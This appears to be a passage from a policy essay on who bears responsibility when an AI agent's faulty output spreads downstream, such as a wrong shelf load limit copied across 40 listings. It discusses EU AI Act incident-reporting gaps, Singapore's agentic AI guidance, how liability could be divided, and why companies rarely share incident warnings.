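Article 15 covers feedback loops directly, but only in systems that continue to learn. That clearly includes a model that trains on its own results. It is less clear whether it includes an agent whose weights never change but which rereads its own notes, or another agent's version of them, even though a loop through a shared folder works the same way whether or not it counts as learning. The 2026 amendments also allow providers and deployers of other AI systems to process sensitive personal data, such as health records, when this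 is strictly necessary to find and correct certain harmful biases. The amendments specifically mention cases where outputs influence later inputs, but they don't require anyone to look for them.

Under *Article 73*, a system can cause a serious incident indirectly, so a harm several hops away could count. The harms include death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights. The law firm Jones Walker (2025) puts the reporting deadlines at 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident. Each deadline starts when the provider learns of the incident, so it never starts if nobody traces the effect back to the provider. Deployers will have to tell the provider about serious incidents they discover, but a company that only read the system's output is not a deployer.

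The report goes to a national authority or, for some systems, to the EU's AI Office. The AI Office handles most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms. It must pass the reported information on to the national authority. Article 73 does not require anyone to warn the other companies that used the faulty output.

The Act leaves out much of the shelf example. Writing specification sheets isn't a high-risk use, so the Act's monitoring and incident-reporting duties don't apply to the agent even if a shelf collapses and hurts somebody, though other product safety laws may apply. Article 50 probably does apply, so the sheet should carry a machine-readable mark showing that a machine wrote it. The mark wouldn't show that the number was wrong or who had copied it.

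The underlying difficulty is that the Act places duties along the chain from an AI system's developers to the organizations that run it, while the system's outputs can reach people outside that chain. Article 25, for example, requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the suppliers of its models, tools and services on the information and technical access they will provide. Many suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt. The retailers never bought or licensed the furniture company's agent, and the people running shopping assistants may never have heard of the company.

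### Singapore's guidance

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It is voluntary guidance for organizations that use agents, so it can cover ordinary office agents that the EU's high-risk rules leave out. Reid and colleagues cite it to support two measures that concern downstream effects. The first is to tag data with its origin and keep the tag through every handoff between agents. In the second, organizations that share a system map which data crosses their boundaries, so each can check the flows against its own legal and contractual duties.

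If every listing kept an origin tag pointing to the specification sheet, the marketplace could find all 40 copies in one search. This would only work if the retailers' software supported the tag and their agents kept it when rewriting the sheet.

The map is less useful for this problem because it shows the flows the participants intend. The marketplace and its retailers would list the specification sheets, but not a shopping assistant that reads a retailer's listing. A map is still useful to compare with the access logs.

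### Three candidates for responsibility

Suppose a shopping assistant reads a marketplace listing for a furniture company's shelf and recommends it for a customer's books. The customer puts 60 kilograms of books on the shelf, and it falls on somebody. The furniture company, the marketplace and the firm that runs the assistant could each have prevented this. Reid and colleagues leave the question of who is legally responsible to lawyers and regulators, but they warn that some harms result from many reasonable actions, so the victim has no decisive contributor to hold responsible.

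The argument for holding the originator responsible is mainly about cost. The furniture company has the engineering drawings and could have checked the number once for everybody. If the 40 retailers were responsible instead, each would have to repeat the check without the drawings. Legal scholars who study the economics of accidents call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider", and they often recommend making it pay for the harm.

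Holding the company responsible would give it a good reason to check its sheets before publishing them. It could also lead the company to publish less, or to attach a disclaimer to everything. If knowing about a reader created a duty to warn that reader, the company might prefer not to keep access logs. It would also be responsible for uses it could not foresee.

The firm that runs the shopping assistant chose to rely on the listing, and it knows how the number will be used. An error that does little harm in a catalog can be dangerous when someone is hanging a shelf above a bed. The firm also has the last chance to check the number, and an injured customer knows which assistant gave the advice. Holding the firm responsible encourages it to record its sources and look for confirmation before giving advice that could hurt someone.

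But confirmation may be impossible to find when all 40 listings come from the same sheet. A cautious firm might then use only large suppliers that offer guarantees, which would shut out small ones with equally good information.

The marketplace has the widest view. It can require origin tags, see which listings share a number and hide all of them within minutes, and a change in its rules applies to every retailer at once. Making it pay for errors that spread through its service would give it a strong incentive to build these tools, but also to delete anything doubtful, exclude retailers it couldn't easily check and collect more data about everyone. The marketplace also doesn't know how much the shelf can hold, and if the assistant had read the number on the furniture company's own website, there would have been no marketplace to hold responsible.

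It seems better to divide the duties among the three parties according to what each knows than to give them all to one. The originator would answer for the accuracy of its claims and for correcting them promptly. The deployer of the consuming agent would answer for checks before actions that are dangerous or hard to reverse, and the platform for keeping logs and passing on warnings. Reid and colleagues recommend something similar within a single organization, where accountability can attach to roles assigned in advance and so does not depend on finding one decisive culprit afterwards. Companies on a marketplace could write the same division into their contracts.

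The open web has no such contracts, so the consuming agent's deployer would have to carry more of the burden. The deployer is the only party certain to know that its agent is about to act on the number.

Dividing the duties could force an injured person to prove three separate failures by three companies. The law could let that person claim the full amount from any company that failed in its duty and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves. This is a familiar solution when several parties cause one injury. It would also give each company a reason to keep records, to show how much of the fault was the others'.

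### Why companies don't share incidents

Suppose one of the 40 retailers notices that 80 kilograms looks wrong and corrects its own listing. If it tells nobody, the other 39 listings stay wrong. The retailer may have little reason to tell anyone, because it has solved its own problem and a public warning might make its product information look unreliable.

Reid and colleagues expect reputational concerns to keep limiting what companies disclose. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor record harms only after they become public, so they contain mostly dramatic cases and rarely the subtle failures that companies find and fix internally. This gap is serious for undeclared channels because a small error that one company catches early may still be spreading at another. Sharing information can help, as it did when investigators compared credentials from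 OpenAI and Hugging Face and connected the two companies' incidents.

Confidentiality is a harder obstacle to sharing warnings than embarrassment. A useful warning about a faulty file identifies the file, the error, the dates and preferably the readers. These details can reveal who a company's customers are, what it plans to sell or where its security is weak. One way to avoid this is to share patterns without the underlying records. In a 2025 trial by Swift, which runs a messaging network for banks, 13 banks improved their fraud detection this way without sharing customer data.

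Patterns help people recognize a type of problem, but people need details to withdraw a particular error. If retailers were warned that some suppliers' sheets overstate load limits, they might be more careful, but they wouldn't know which shelf to remove. The marketplace could circulate a fingerprint of the faulty sheet, which retailers could compare with their own files without showing those files to anyone. This would find exact copies but miss any listing in which an agent had rewritten the text and kept only the number.

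Companies may also worry that a warning will become evidence against them in court. Reid and colleagues note that operators of different platforms have no forum for coordinating their response to an incident and no clear legal protection for acting together. They suggest that federated systems make incident reporting a condition of membership and agree on a joint response plan before anything goes wrong. The marketplace could require retailers to report wrong safety information within a day and promise not to penalize those who report promptly, but it could not stop an injured customer from suing.
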